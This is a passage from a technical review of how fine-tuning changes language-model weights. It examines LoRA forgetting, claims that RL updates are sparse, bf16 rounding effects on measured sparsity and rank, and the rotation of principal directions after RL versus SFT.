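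*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that low rank itself caused forgetting. It reports nearly identical forgetting for ranks 1 to 32 when the tasks' updates used almost perpendicular sets of directions. The paper suggests this is because LoRA's gradients had an effective rank close to 1 whatever rank the developer chose. On real benchmarks the pattern held only approximately, with forgetting varying across ranks by 10% to 19% of its average.

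### What the intruders disturb

Forgetting may also come from changes to W₀'s existing directions. Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, trained an image classifier with rank-32 LoRAs that each started from 32 consecutive singular directions of W₀. Maximum accuracy on the new images was similar for every starting point. LoRAs that started from the strongest or weakest directions caused the most forgetting, and those that started from the middle caused the least.

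To find out why, Quercia and colleagues computed U₀ᵀWV₀, which expresses the fine-tuned matrix W in terms of W₀'s output directions U₀ and input directions V₀. Before training, this gives a table with W₀'s singular values on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. After training, changes on the diagonal mean that old directions became stronger or weaker, and nonzero entries elsewhere mean that inputs along one old direction now produce outputs along another. LoRAs that started from either end of the spectrum changed W₀'s strongest direction more than those that started from the middle. Deleting directions from the original model one at a time showed that losing the strongest ones caused the most forgetting, so they trace the damage to these directions. Intruders could still be harmful under this account, because adding one strong direction can also change how a matrix acts along the old ones.

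A formula from Wang and colleagues helps to separate an update's novelty from its harm. It applies to a single linear layer for which W₀ gives the best possible predictions on the pretraining data. The increase in loss is then the average squared length of ΔWx over the pretraining inputs x, which, with the SVD of ΔW, equals

Σ σᵢ² × average of (vᵢᵀx)².

In this simple model, a change does harm if it is strong and ordinary inputs activate its input direction, vᵢ. Its output direction, uᵢ, does not affect the damage, even if it is unlike any in W₀. In a deep network, later layers may respond more to some output directions than to others, so a new output direction could still matter, but its effect would also depend on those layers.

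Weakening the intruders restores part of the model's ability to predict its pretraining text, so part of the damage depends on them. This result does not show which computation they disturb. The average loss could rise because the model has lost particular facts, or because its predictions on ordinary text have shifted toward its fine-tuning data. Telling these apart requires running the model on different kinds of text, measuring how strongly each kind activates the intruder's input direction, and tracing how the intruder's output affects later layers.

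## Does reinforcement learning change only a small subnetwork?

RL tends to cause less forgetting than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of models with each method. RL left scores on unrelated tests nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them as it improved the new skill. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest a possible reason. They found that RL changes only about 5% to 30% of a model's weights, which they call a subnetwork, while SFT changes nearly all of them. The changed weights could be a part of the network especially suited to the task, or they could simply be the ones that the training settings happened to move.

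### Counting changed weights in released models

Mukherjee and colleagues compared published models before and after RL, and counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 10⁻⁵. All the models had undergone full fine-tuning, with nothing in the objective to encourage sparsity.

| Model | Method | Generates answers during training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B | GRPO | Yes | 68.5% |
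| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | Yes | 77.0% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | Yes | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO | Yes | 86.0% |
| Mistral 7B | ORPO | No | 76.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | KTO | No | 81.2% |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | No | 81.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | SimPO | No | 86.5% |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | No | 95.2% |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | No | 96.0% |

In three SFT models, only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same.

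Mukherjee and colleagues count all ten models as trained with RL, but ORPO, KTO and SimPO, like DPO, use a fixed set of judged answers. Training left 68.5% to 86.0% of the weights unchanged in the first four models, which learned from their own answers. The two highest percentages among the ten models come from DPO and KTO.

The full range is also wider than the table shows. An appendix lists a second ORPO model at 53.2%. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, the PPO model's figure falls from 80.8% to 52.5%, though DeepSeek Math's barely changes. Zhu and colleagues measured one RL model at 36.3%, using a test that scales with the size of each weight.

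RL diffs are usually sparser than SFT diffs, but the ranges overlap, so sparsity alone can't identify the training method. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) applied the 10⁻⁵ tolerance to 13 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Most SFT models left less than a quarter of their weights unchanged, but one left 60.4% unchanged, compared with 46.5% for one of the RL models.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' models, RL changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every layer and matrix. The exception was the layer normalisation weights, which rescale the numbers passing through the network and barely changed. Wu and colleagues found that these weights also barely changed in SFT models, so this is not specific to RL.

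Mukherjee and colleagues report ranks for four models, whose updates averaged between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum rank. But they measured rank by counting singular values above a threshold, and that count is close to the maximum for almost any update from full fine-tuning, even a very sparse one. Changing a random 0.2% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix by random amounts gives nearly full rank. Shenfeld and colleagues also found full-rank updates with every training method they compared, including SFT. Near-full rank is therefore compatible with Cai and colleagues' finding that one strengthened direction per matrix preserved nearly all of RL's reasoning gains.

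### Retraining the subnetwork alone

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the changed weights were enough by themselves:

1. Fine-tune the whole model and record which weights end up different. This record is called the mask.
2. Return to the starting weights and train again with the same data, settings and number of steps.
3. At every step, set the gradient to zero for each weight outside the mask, so that only the subnetwork can change.
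4. Compare the two finished models.

Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that training the subnetwork alone produces nearly the same model as training every weight. They trained models both ways, using DPO on Tulu 3 8B and PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two resulting models matched on 94.0% of their weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, they matched on all of them. Training only the subnetwork also gave a higher average test score than full training, 41.9% versus 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% versus 69.8% for PRIME.

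The agreement figures need a baseline, because weights outside the mask match automatically. If these runs were about as sparse as the released models, the starting model would already match the fully trained one on roughly 81% of weights for DPO and 77% for PRIME. Retraining would then have brought about two thirds of the weights in the DPO mask and three fifths of those in the PRIME mask into agreement. That is still a substantial share, and it suggests that freezing the other weights had little effect on the final values of the weights in the mask.

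The perfect agreement at 10⁻⁴ is weaker evidence. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. A weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 10⁻⁴. Many of the starting model's weights might therefore agree this closely too.

The test scores are also weak evidence that these particular weights matter. PRIME's gain is 12 more correct answers on the 500 problems in MATH-500, which could be chance. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report a control run with a random mask of the same size, which might have done just as well. Such a mask would still let about 1.5 billion weights train, roughly 500 times as many parameters as in the rank-1 LoRA that matched full fine-tuning in Thinking Machines' RL experiments.

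The procedure also doesn't save any training, because a developer has to complete a full run to find the mask. It could save some if a mask from one run also worked for another.

### Do separate runs change the same weights?

To find out, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the masks of pairs of runs by computing the share of one run's changed weights that the other run also changed. If the positions were unrelated, this share would equal the fraction of all weights that the other run changed, so that fraction is the chance baseline.

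| What differed | Run 1's changes also in run 2 | Chance | Run 2's changes also in run 1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% | 60.6% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 26.7% | 14.6% | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 59.1% | 23.0% | 33.2% | 12.9% |

In the last row, run 1 used DPO and run 2 used PRIME. All the overlaps are well above chance, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a subnetwork that partly carries over between tasks. They propose finding a mask with a method that needs little compute, such as DPO, and reusing the mask for RL that needs more. In this example, the DPO mask would have frozen two thirds of the weights that PRIME changed. They did not test whether that would harm the result.

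When two runs used the same data and algorithm but different random seeds, about 40% of the weights that changed in one run did not change in the other. The chance baseline is also too low because it is calculated as if every weight were equally likely to change. Rounding makes small weights easier to change than large ones, so even two runs that learned unrelated things would share more changed weights than the baseline.

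The overlap also doesn't show whether two runs change the same weight in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues compared the updates of two RL models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and those of a pair of 1.5-billion-parameter models. In nearly every layer, the two updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity near zero.

In their 7-billion-parameter pair, training changed 14.3% of one model's weights and 23.3% of the other's. By chance, about 3.3% of weights would have changed in both models, but 11.5% did. The two changes had opposite signs in 5.6% of all weights, almost half of the shared positions, so their directions matched about as often as expected by chance.

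This is not true of every pair. A mathematics model and a coding model, both with 1.5 billion parameters, shared 18.5% of positions and had opposite signs in only 1.9%. Independent runs would be unlikely to agree this closely, so the two models may share part of their training history.

Wu and colleagues were studying model merging, which combines separately trained models without further training, in the simplest case by averaging their weights. The 7-billion-parameter RL pair scored 72.5% and 80.1% on the MATH benchmark, but the averaged model scored 63.0%, below the 71.5% of the model they both started from. Averaging two SFT models that scored 71.5% and 45.5% produced a model that scored 71.9%. But a smaller pair of SFT models merged poorly, scoring 40.8% and 57.2% separately and 45.3% when averaged.

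Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to separate RL runs finding unrelated "shortcuts" through the space of possible weights. Conflicting signs seem to account for part of it. At each conflicting position, they kept only the change from the model whose outputs were more sensitive to its own change. The merged pair then reached 70.8%, compared with 63.5% for the rest of their method without this step. But the mathematics and coding models also merged badly, despite having few conflicts. Averaging them produced a model that solved 15.2% of the HumanEval programming problems, compared with 36.6% for the coding model alone.

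### Does the training data explain the sparsity?

Mukherjee and colleagues think RL updates are sparse mainly because the training data is close to what the model would already write. In RL, the model learns from its own answers. Before DPO, developers often apply SFT on similar data, which makes the model more likely to produce the preferred answers. Ordinary SFT may instead train the model on text it would rarely produce.

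Their best evidence comes from rejection sampling, a form of SFT in which the model writes several answers to each problem and trains only on the correct ones. This left 91.2% of the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B unchanged, and a version that repeats the process left 69.4% unchanged. Both figures are within the range for RL, so SFT does not have to produce dense updates.

The KL penalty and gradient clipping both limit how far training can move a model, but they explain little of the sparsity. Removing them from a GRPO run lowered it only from 69.8% to 68.8%. Longer training makes updates denser, but the effect seems to weaken over time. In a PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell gradually and levelled off near 80%, and it was still 86.0% in DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 20 times as many steps.

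The evidence that DPO gives dense updates on unfamiliar data is much weaker. It comes mainly from Zephyr-7B-beta, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as trained with DPO but without SFT first. They give its sparsity as 7.7% in a table and 6.8% in the text. But Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) report in *Zephyr* that they started DPO from an SFT model, and that models without SFT could not learn from the preference data at all. If the sparsity figure compares Zephyr with the original Mistral-7B, it includes the changes from SFT, which had a peak learning rate 40 times that of DPO. Mukherjee and colleagues' table also gives 6.8% for DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, but this repeats the SFT figure in the row above, and the text describes no such run.

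The ORPO model in the paper's own list is a counterexample. It was trained from the base version of Mistral-7B on a fixed set of answers, with no earlier SFT, yet training left 76.9% of its weights unchanged.

The runs also differed in learning rate. *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report for two of the DPO models, gives 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the 8-billion-parameter model and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for the 70-billion-parameter one. Mukherjee and colleagues note that larger models tend to have sparser updates, but here the larger model, with 95.2% of its weights unchanged against 81.4% for the smaller, also had the lower learning rate. Batch size, the number of examples per step, may matter too, because smaller batches mean more steps in each pass over the data. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO themselves from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, using batches of 32 examples, only 63.3% of the weights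 stayed the same.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, call the learning rate the primary factor controlling how many stored weights change at each step. In their experiments, RL became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and they note that developers typically use lower rates for RL than for SFT. Training on familiar data therefore tends to coincide with a low learning rate. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the learning rate of their rejection-sampling run, so even their best evidence can't separate the effect of familiar data from that of a low learning rate.

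One proposed explanation is that a model's weights need little change when it already finds an answer likely. But Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradients by their typical size, so making every gradient ten times smaller leaves the steps about the same size. Familiar data would have to reduce the total change in some other way, such as by making successive steps cancel out.

*Do We Need Adam?* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, provides some evidence of this. It compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. In SFT the two pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.997, while in RL the similarity was −0.007. Steps in unrelated directions partly cancel, which would leave the weights closer to where they started. Measuring sparsity after SFT and RL runs with the same learning rate and number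 of steps would show how much this cancellation contributes.

The main experiment in the follow-up held the task fixed and changed the optimiser. SGD, the simplest optimiser, multiplies the gradient by one learning rate for all weights. With momentum, it uses a running average of gradients instead. RMSProp omits momentum but, like Adam, adjusts the step size for each weight. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B after RL on mathematics problems. AdamW is the standard version of Adam. The last column gives the number of directions needed for 99% of the energy, apparently as a percentage of full rank.

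| Optimiser | Weights unchanged | Average score on six tests | 99% energy rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 91.30% | 69.5% | 88.5 |
| RMSProp | 86.47% | 71.1% | 85.0 |
| SGD with momentum | 99.99% | 67.3% | 25.9 |
| SGD | 99.99% | 70.0% | 26.1 |

When the same model was trained on its own answers to the same problems, AdamW changed nearly 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%, yet the scores were almost the same. The size of the subnetwork therefore depends heavily on the optimiser, and most of AdamW's changes were apparently unnecessary for the score. AdamW seems to change more weights because it adjusts the step size for each one, which enlarges the steps of weights with small gradients.

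In an 8-billion-parameter model, 0.01% is about 800,000 weights, fewer than a rank-1 LoRA trains. The count again excludes changes of up to 10⁻⁵, so smaller changes to other weights may also contribute to the score. SGD's updates have lower rank partly because they are sparse. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, 0.01% is about 1,700 entries, which limits the rank of the change to about 41% of the maximum.

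Even the weights that end up unchanged receive a training signal. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of gradients were nonzero at each step. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training in 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit format bf16 eliminated the sparsity and gave identical performance, which suggests that so many weights appear unchanged because of rounding.

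## How much of that sparsity comes from rounding?

Comparing two saved models reveals only the changes that their number format can record. Developers usually store models in bf16, which has far fewer possible values than float32, the 32-bit format that optimisers normally use for arithmetic. At the low learning rates of RL, a weight can receive thousands of updates and still have the same stored value.

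### The gaps between bf16 numbers

A bf16 number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The exponent selects a range between two consecutive powers of two, such as 1/64 to 1/32, and the fraction divides that range into 2⁷ = 128 equal gaps. For a weight w with 2ᵉ ≤ |w| < 2ᵉ⁺¹, the gap between neighbouring values is 2ᵉ⁻⁷, so larger weights have wider gaps. Rounding goes to the nearest value, so a weight that starts exactly on a stored value has to move by half a gap, which is between 0.2% and 0.4% of the weight, before the stored value changes.

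Miahi and Belilovsky ran RL at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is also roughly how much one step changes a single weight. The table shows the effect of such steps on two weights.

| | Weight near 0.02 | Weight near 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between neighbouring values | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Movement needed to change the stored value | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Steps needed, all in one direction | about 20 | 1 |

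Whether the small updates are lost depends on how the developer stores the weights during training. In mixed-precision training, the optimiser keeps a float32 master copy of the weights and adds every update to it. The model computes with a bf16 copy, which is rounded from the master copy after each step. Small updates therefore accumulate in the master copy until the rounded value changes. If the developer keeps the weights only in bf16, rounding discards each small update immediately, and the weight near 0.02 never moves, however many such updates it receives.

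Miahi and Belilovsky also prove a limit on the size of a step. If β₁ and β₂ are the decay rates of Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square, and η is the learning rate, then after many steps

|Δw| ≤ η √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)).

With the usual software defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit on a step is 10η. A steady gradient gives a step of exactly η, and a gradient that keeps changing sign gives a smaller one. A step of η equals |w|/256, the upper end of the half-gap range, at a critical weight size of 256η, or about 0.0008 at this learning rate. In five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, between 94.8% and 97.6% of the weights were larger than that. Even a step of 10η would usually leave the median weight unchanged.

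### What a fixed tolerance misses

The same spacing explains why the fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ that Mukherjee and colleagues used misses some changes in small weights. Near 0.0005, a weight can move two stored values away, a distance of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues give the more extreme example of a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. The test misses this change, even though the weight moves by about 130 stored values. Near 0.02, any change in the stored value is at least 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, so the tolerance makes no difference.

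The dividing line is at about 0.002, where the gap between adjacent bf16 values first exceeds 10⁻⁵. When both models are in bf16, the test's only possible error is to count changed small weights as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues also warn of the opposite error, giving the example of 1,024.001 and 1,024.002, but bf16 rounds both numbers to the same value, so this pair could not occur in two bf16 files.

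The size of the error depends on how many small weights a model has. Tightening the tolerance to 10⁻⁸ lowered the measured sparsity of Mukherjee and colleagues' PPO model by 28 percentage points, so more than a quarter of its weights had changed by less than 10⁻⁵. Only weights smaller than about 0.002 in magnitude can change by so little.

Zhu and colleagues instead allow a difference of 0.1%. Two different bf16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so for bf16 files this is the same as testing for exact equality. The table shows some of their measurements, published in November 2025.

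| Starting model | Training | Data | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | Mathematics and code | 0.6% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SFT | Mixed | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | Mathematics | 18.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | Mixed | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | RL | Mathematics | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL | Mathematics | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RL | Mathematics | 79.7% |
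| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RL | Mathematics | 91.7% |

Across all the models they examined, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. The RL figures are lower than many that Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but the two groups measured different models, so the exact test accounts for only part of the difference. The gap between RL and SFT remains under the exact test and is clearest for Qwen3-14B-Base, whose SFT and RL versions started from the same weights and reached similar scores in mathematics.

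### One step and a whole run

These figures compare a model before and after an entire run. Two studies from 2026 looked at single training steps instead, with the aim of reducing network traffic. In large RL systems, one group of machines trains the model while another uses it to write answers, and the first group must keep sending new weights to the second.

Miahi and Belilovsky trained the five models on mathematics for 400 steps. Although nearly every gradient was nonzero, about 99% of the bf16 weights kept their value at each step. Even in the step with the most changes, more than 98% stayed the same. In a separate mixed-precision run, more than 99.4% were unchanged.

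*SparseRL-Sync* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the same updates in several number formats. It compared the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B just before and just after each update during training under five RL setups. In every setup, more than 99.4% of the float32 master weights changed, compared with 0.6% to 0.7% of the weights in the bf16 copy. The table shows the results for GRPO.

| Format | Fraction bits | Weights changed in one update |
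|---|---|---|
| float32 | 23 | 99.46% |
| FP16 | 10 | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 7 | 0.61% |
| FP8 | 2 or 3 | 0.07% |

All four rows describe the same training process, so they differ only because of the formats. FP16 has the same number of bits as bf16 but uses three more of them for the fraction. The gaps between the values it can represent are therefore eight times narrower for most weights, and four times as many changes remain after rounding.

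The sparsity is real for the running model because it computes with the bf16 copy, so an update that doesn't change this copy can't affect the next answer. Miahi and Belilovsky used this sparsity to send only the changed values of a 7-billion-parameter model, which cut each transfer from 14 gigabytes to about 108 megabytes. The receiving machines still had exactly the same bf16 weights as the trainer.

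Even if each step leaves 99% of the weights unchanged, far fewer may be unchanged at the end. If each step changed a random 1%, fewer than 2% of the weights would keep their original value after 400 steps. In practice, steps mostly change the same weights again. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared weights 32 steps apart, more than 97% were equal, compared with about 72% if the changes had been independent. Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that, in a typical matrix, about half the positions that changed in the second update had also changed in the first. Of the positions that changed in the tenth, around three quarters had changed in some earlier update, compared with less than 10% expected by chance.

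Rounding would produce much of this repetition. A weight near 0.0005 can change at every step, while one near 0.02 rarely can. A weight whose float32 value is near the boundary between two bf16 values can also flip back and forth between them.

### Did training touch the unchanged weights?

In every RL model on Mukherjee and colleagues' main list, at least 68.5% of the weights are unchanged after training, but those weights may still have moved during it. After a mixed-precision run, an unchanged bf16 weight is one whose movements added up to less than about half the gap between adjacent bf16 values. Zhu and colleagues read the original paper as attributing the sparsity to zero gradients. The per-step measurements rule out that explanation for the runs they cover, since nearly every weight had a nonzero gradient and nearly every float32 weight moved.

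Three experiments altered the training. In one, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL, and most of the sparsity disappeared. This shows that the unchanged weights could change and had nonzero gradients. It doesn't show how much movement rounding hid in the original run, because a higher rate also moves every weight further.

When Shenfeld and colleagues trained in float32 rather than bf16, the sparsity vanished and performance stayed the same. This suggests that bf16 did not protect old abilities by freezing most of the network, or hold back new ones.

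The third case was accidental and did not involve RL. In a first round of fine-tuning runs, Altaf stored the weights in bf16 throughout training, and 77% to 98% of them never changed. Altaf discarded these runs and kept the weights in float32 in later ones, where at most 0.001% were unchanged. So bf16 storage can make other kinds of fine-tuning look as sparse as RL.

A low learning rate alone doesn't keep a weight in place for a whole mixed-precision run. Zhu and colleagues used a rate of 10⁻⁶ in their RL runs. If each step were that large, 3,000 steps in one direction would move a weight by 0.003, about 50 times half the gap between adjacent BF16 values near 0.02. For a weight to stay in place, its steps must be much smaller than the learning rate or largely cancel out.

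By a rough calculation, cancellation between steps could leave many weights at their original stored values. If each of the 3,000 steps went up or down at random, the typical net movement would be √3,000 × 10⁻⁶, or about 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. That is slightly less than half the gap between stored values near 0.02, so about 73% of weights of this size would end the run with their original stored value, despite having moved at every step. Near 0.005, where the gaps are four times narrower, only about 22% would. Real RL steps can't be entirely random, or the model would learn nothing. But the follow-up study by Mukherjee's group found that successive gradients were nearly unrelated in RL and nearly parallel in SFT. Together with the higher learning rates of SFT, this could make RL updates much sparser than SFT updates even if RL had no special subnetwork to train.

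### Why the same positions keep changing

Zhu and colleagues accept that bf16 hides small updates but argue that precision alone cannot explain the sparsity. Their software, like most RL software, stores the optimiser's running averages and sums gradients in float32. A weight that training pushes steadily in one direction should therefore eventually show a change. They conclude that something must be directing the larger changes to particular weights.

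Their evidence is that separate runs change many of the same positions. They compared five models that different developers had trained with RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, using different data and algorithms. For each pair, they divided the number of weights that changed in both models by the number that changed in at least one. In the matrices of one layer, this overlap averaged between 0.55 and 0.60, compared with the 0.37 to 0.47 expected if the positions were independent. The shared changes also formed stripes along whole rows or columns. Within a single run, the same rows stood out after 240, 720 and 1,200 steps, while the number of changed weights kept growing.

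As with Mukherjee and colleagues' masks, the chance level is too low because small weights change more easily, and the effect can be large. Suppose that in each run the smaller half of the weights had a 90% chance of changing and the larger half a 30% chance, and that the runs had nothing else in common. Their overlap would be 0.60, while the formula for chance would give 0.43. The query matrices have nearly the same values, 0.58 and 0.43. A fairer baseline would shuffle the changed positions only among weights of similar size.

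Zhu and colleagues find that RL changes small weights more often than chance, and they attribute this to the lower threshold that small weights have to cross. They count weight size among the ways the pretrained model influences the update. The stripes are harder to attribute to rounding, although rounding would also make rows with smaller weights stand out. Zhu and colleagues trace the rest of the pattern to the pretrained model's main directions, a separate claim with its own experiments.

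Miahi and Belilovsky emphasize the learning rate more. They argue that bf16 leaves gaps between the values it can represent, and that RL's low learning rates make most updates too small to move a weight to the next value. The start of their runs supports this. Over the first 20 steps, the learning rate rose from zero to its full value, and the share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to its lowest point, about 98%. It then recovered to about 99%, which they attribute to Adam's running averages stabilizing.

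The two accounts are compatible. The learning rate and the size of the weights largely determine how many bf16 values change in one step. Over thousands of steps, which large weights move far enough to show a change depends on whether their updates keep pointing the same way, and the pretrained model may well influence this.

### Rounding also distorts rank

Rounding can turn a low-rank update into a high-rank one. Suppose training adds a rank-one diff to a bf16 matrix, and every entry of the diff is about 10⁻⁵. Saving the result in bf16 erases the change wherever the weight is larger than about 0.004, and elsewhere rounds it to a multiple of the spacing between adjacent bf16 values. Large and small weights are scattered through the matrix in a pattern unrelated to the diff's rank-one structure, so the saved diff is a scattered set of entries and normally has a high rank.

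Altaf estimated how much of this had happened in released models. For each pair of models, the procedure is:

1. For every weight, draw a random error of up to half a gap for each of the two models.
2. Subtract one set of errors from the other, which gives a matrix of simulated rounding error.
3. Find the largest singular value of that matrix. This is the rounding floor.
4. Count the singular values of the real diff that exceed the floor.

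By Weyl's inequality, rounding errors can't by themselves create a direction stronger than their own largest singular value. So any direction above the floor must contain some real change, as long as the simulated errors are at least as strong as the real ones. The table gives results for five pairs.

| Change | Size relative to original weights | Entries exactly zero | Threshold count | Directions above the floor |
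|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 39% | 0.908 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to RL | 0.3% | 52% | 0.922 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14% | 0.969 | 78% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 2% | 0.980 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to mathematics model | 156% | 0.1% | 0.990 | 100% |

By the threshold count, the RL stage of OLMo 2 uses 92% of the possible directions, but only 3% are stronger than anything rounding could have produced. The other directions may still contain real changes, because the rounding simulation overestimates the noise in small diffs. The simulation draws the two models' errors independently, but when a weight hardly moves, it rounds the same way in both models, so the errors cancel and leave an exact zero. Altaf therefore reports the share of zeros as evidence that doesn't depend on the simulation.

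Rounding affects the stable rank less because it mostly adds weak directions, which the stable rank largely ignores. Altaf still draws no conclusions about preference training from the two OLMo diffs and relies on a separate DPO run with float32 weights. In that run the stable rank was 0.053 of the maximum, compared with 0.436 for noise, so a DPO diff can be highly concentrated without rounding. The threshold count in the same run was 0.966, so a high count doesn't require rounding either.

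### Before measuring a diff

A few inexpensive checks would catch most of these problems.

1. **Check that one model descends from the other.** The cosine similarity between the two sets of weights was at least 0.99 for the instruct models and OLMo stages that Altaf measured, but only 0.20 to 0.60 for models with much longer specialised training. A value near zero means that one model is probably not the other's parent.
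2. **Find out which format training used, as well as which format the files use.** A float32 file made from bf16 weights has the same gaps as bf16. Developers who run their own training can avoid the problem by keeping the weights in float32 and saving that copy.
3. **Count the entries that are exactly equal.** For two bf16 files this needs no tolerance. A large share of zeros in the diff of a fully fine-tuned model is a warning that rounding has removed part of the update.
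4. **Compare the singular values with the rounding floor** before reporting a rank, above all when the diff is smaller than about 1% of the original weights.
5. **Report the number of steps between the two models and the learning rate.** Otherwise readers can't tell whether "99% unchanged" describes one step or a whole run.
6. **Check that edits survive being saved.** When Altaf shrank the whole update of Qwen3-0.6B very slightly, saving the result in bf16 introduced an error 88% as large as the intended change. A test of the saved model would have revealed almost nothing about the edit.

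## Do reinforcement-learning updates avoid the pretrained model's main directions?

Zhu and colleagues trace the recurring pattern of changed weights to the pretrained model's principal directions, the singular vectors of W₀ with the largest singular values. They argue that RL barely changes these directions, whereas SFT does change them. In their explanation, the Three-Gate Theory, RL keeps each training step small, the structure of the pretrained model steers the step away from the principal directions, and bf16 rounding then hides the smallest changes.

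### From a small step to a small rotation

RL trains on answers that the current model writes, and most algorithms stop rewarding a change once it has moved a word's probability by more than a set fraction. One step therefore can't move the model's answer probabilities very far. Suppose the KL divergence between the model after the step and the model before it is at most K. For a small step Δ, taken over all the weights, this divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F (the Fisher information) measures how strongly the answer probabilities respond to movement in each direction. If they respond with a strength of at least μ in every direction the step uses, then

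‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ),

where ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared changes. No single matrix can change by more than the whole model does, so the same limit applies to each ΔW.

To link the size of ΔW to the principal directions, Zhu and colleagues use principal angles. Let the columns of U₀ be the k strongest output directions of W₀, and let the columns of U be those of the fine-tuned matrix W. Each set spans a k-dimensional subspace. The principal angles θ₁, …, θₖ between the two subspaces satisfy

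cos θᵢ = the i-th singular value of U₀ᵀU.

If the subspaces coincide, every angle is zero. If some direction in one is perpendicular to all of the other, the largest angle is 90°. The same calculation works for input directions. A standard result, Wedin's theorem, then gives the bound

sin θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γ,

where θ is the largest principal angle, ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of ΔW, and γ is the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th singular values of W₀. Two directions of nearly equal strength mix easily, so a small gap allows a large rotation. Strictly, the theorem measures the gap from the k-th singular value of W₀ to the (k+1)-th of W. With γ taken from W₀ alone, the bound can fail, because a change slightly larger than γ/2 can swap the two directions. The difference is negligible when ‖ΔW‖₂ is much smaller than γ.

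Neither inequality is specific to RL, and the second holds for any small update. In the models that Cai and colleagues truncated, the strongest direction of a diff had a strength of roughly 0.002 after RL and 0.8 after SFT. With a gap of 0.1, the bound limits the rotation after RL to about 1° but doesn't limit the rotation after SFT. The first inequality covers only one step, and small steps in the same direction can add up over a long run.

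The inequalities also don't establish that RL steers updates away from the principal directions. A limit on KL allows a longer step in directions that barely affect the model's answers, but it also allows a shorter step in a sensitive direction. Measurements are needed to tell whether RL updates avoid the principal directions more than their small size would imply.

### Rotation after RL and SFT

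Zhu and colleagues compared RL and SFT on two models. On Qwen3-8B, RL followed SFT. On Qwen3-14B-Base, both methods started from the base model and reached similar mathematics scores. In both cases, RL rotated the principal subspaces much less than SFT did and left the singular values nearly unchanged.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, repeated these measurements on Qwen3-8B and added a third training method, on-policy distillation. The model writes its own answers, as in RL, but a stronger model guides it at every word. Spectral drift in the table is the size of the change in the list of singular values divided by the size of the original list.

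| Training | Rotation in an example layer | Spectral drift | Weights changed in bf16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | above 10° | about 10⁻³ | 92.7% |
| On-policy distillation | about 1° | about 10⁻⁴ | 46.3% |
| RL | below 0.5° | about 10⁻⁵ | 27.8% |

The order could reflect only the size of the updates. Spectral drift cannot exceed the size of ΔW relative to W₀, and for small updates the rotation grows in proportion to ΔW. On-policy distillation made a substantially larger total change than RL, so it should rotate the matrices more even if both methods treat the principal directions alike. Zhu and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B models with matching mathematics scores, but this doesn't make the updates equal in size. A fairer test would shrink the SFT diff to the size of the RL diff before measuring the angles, and include a random diff of that size as a noise baseline.

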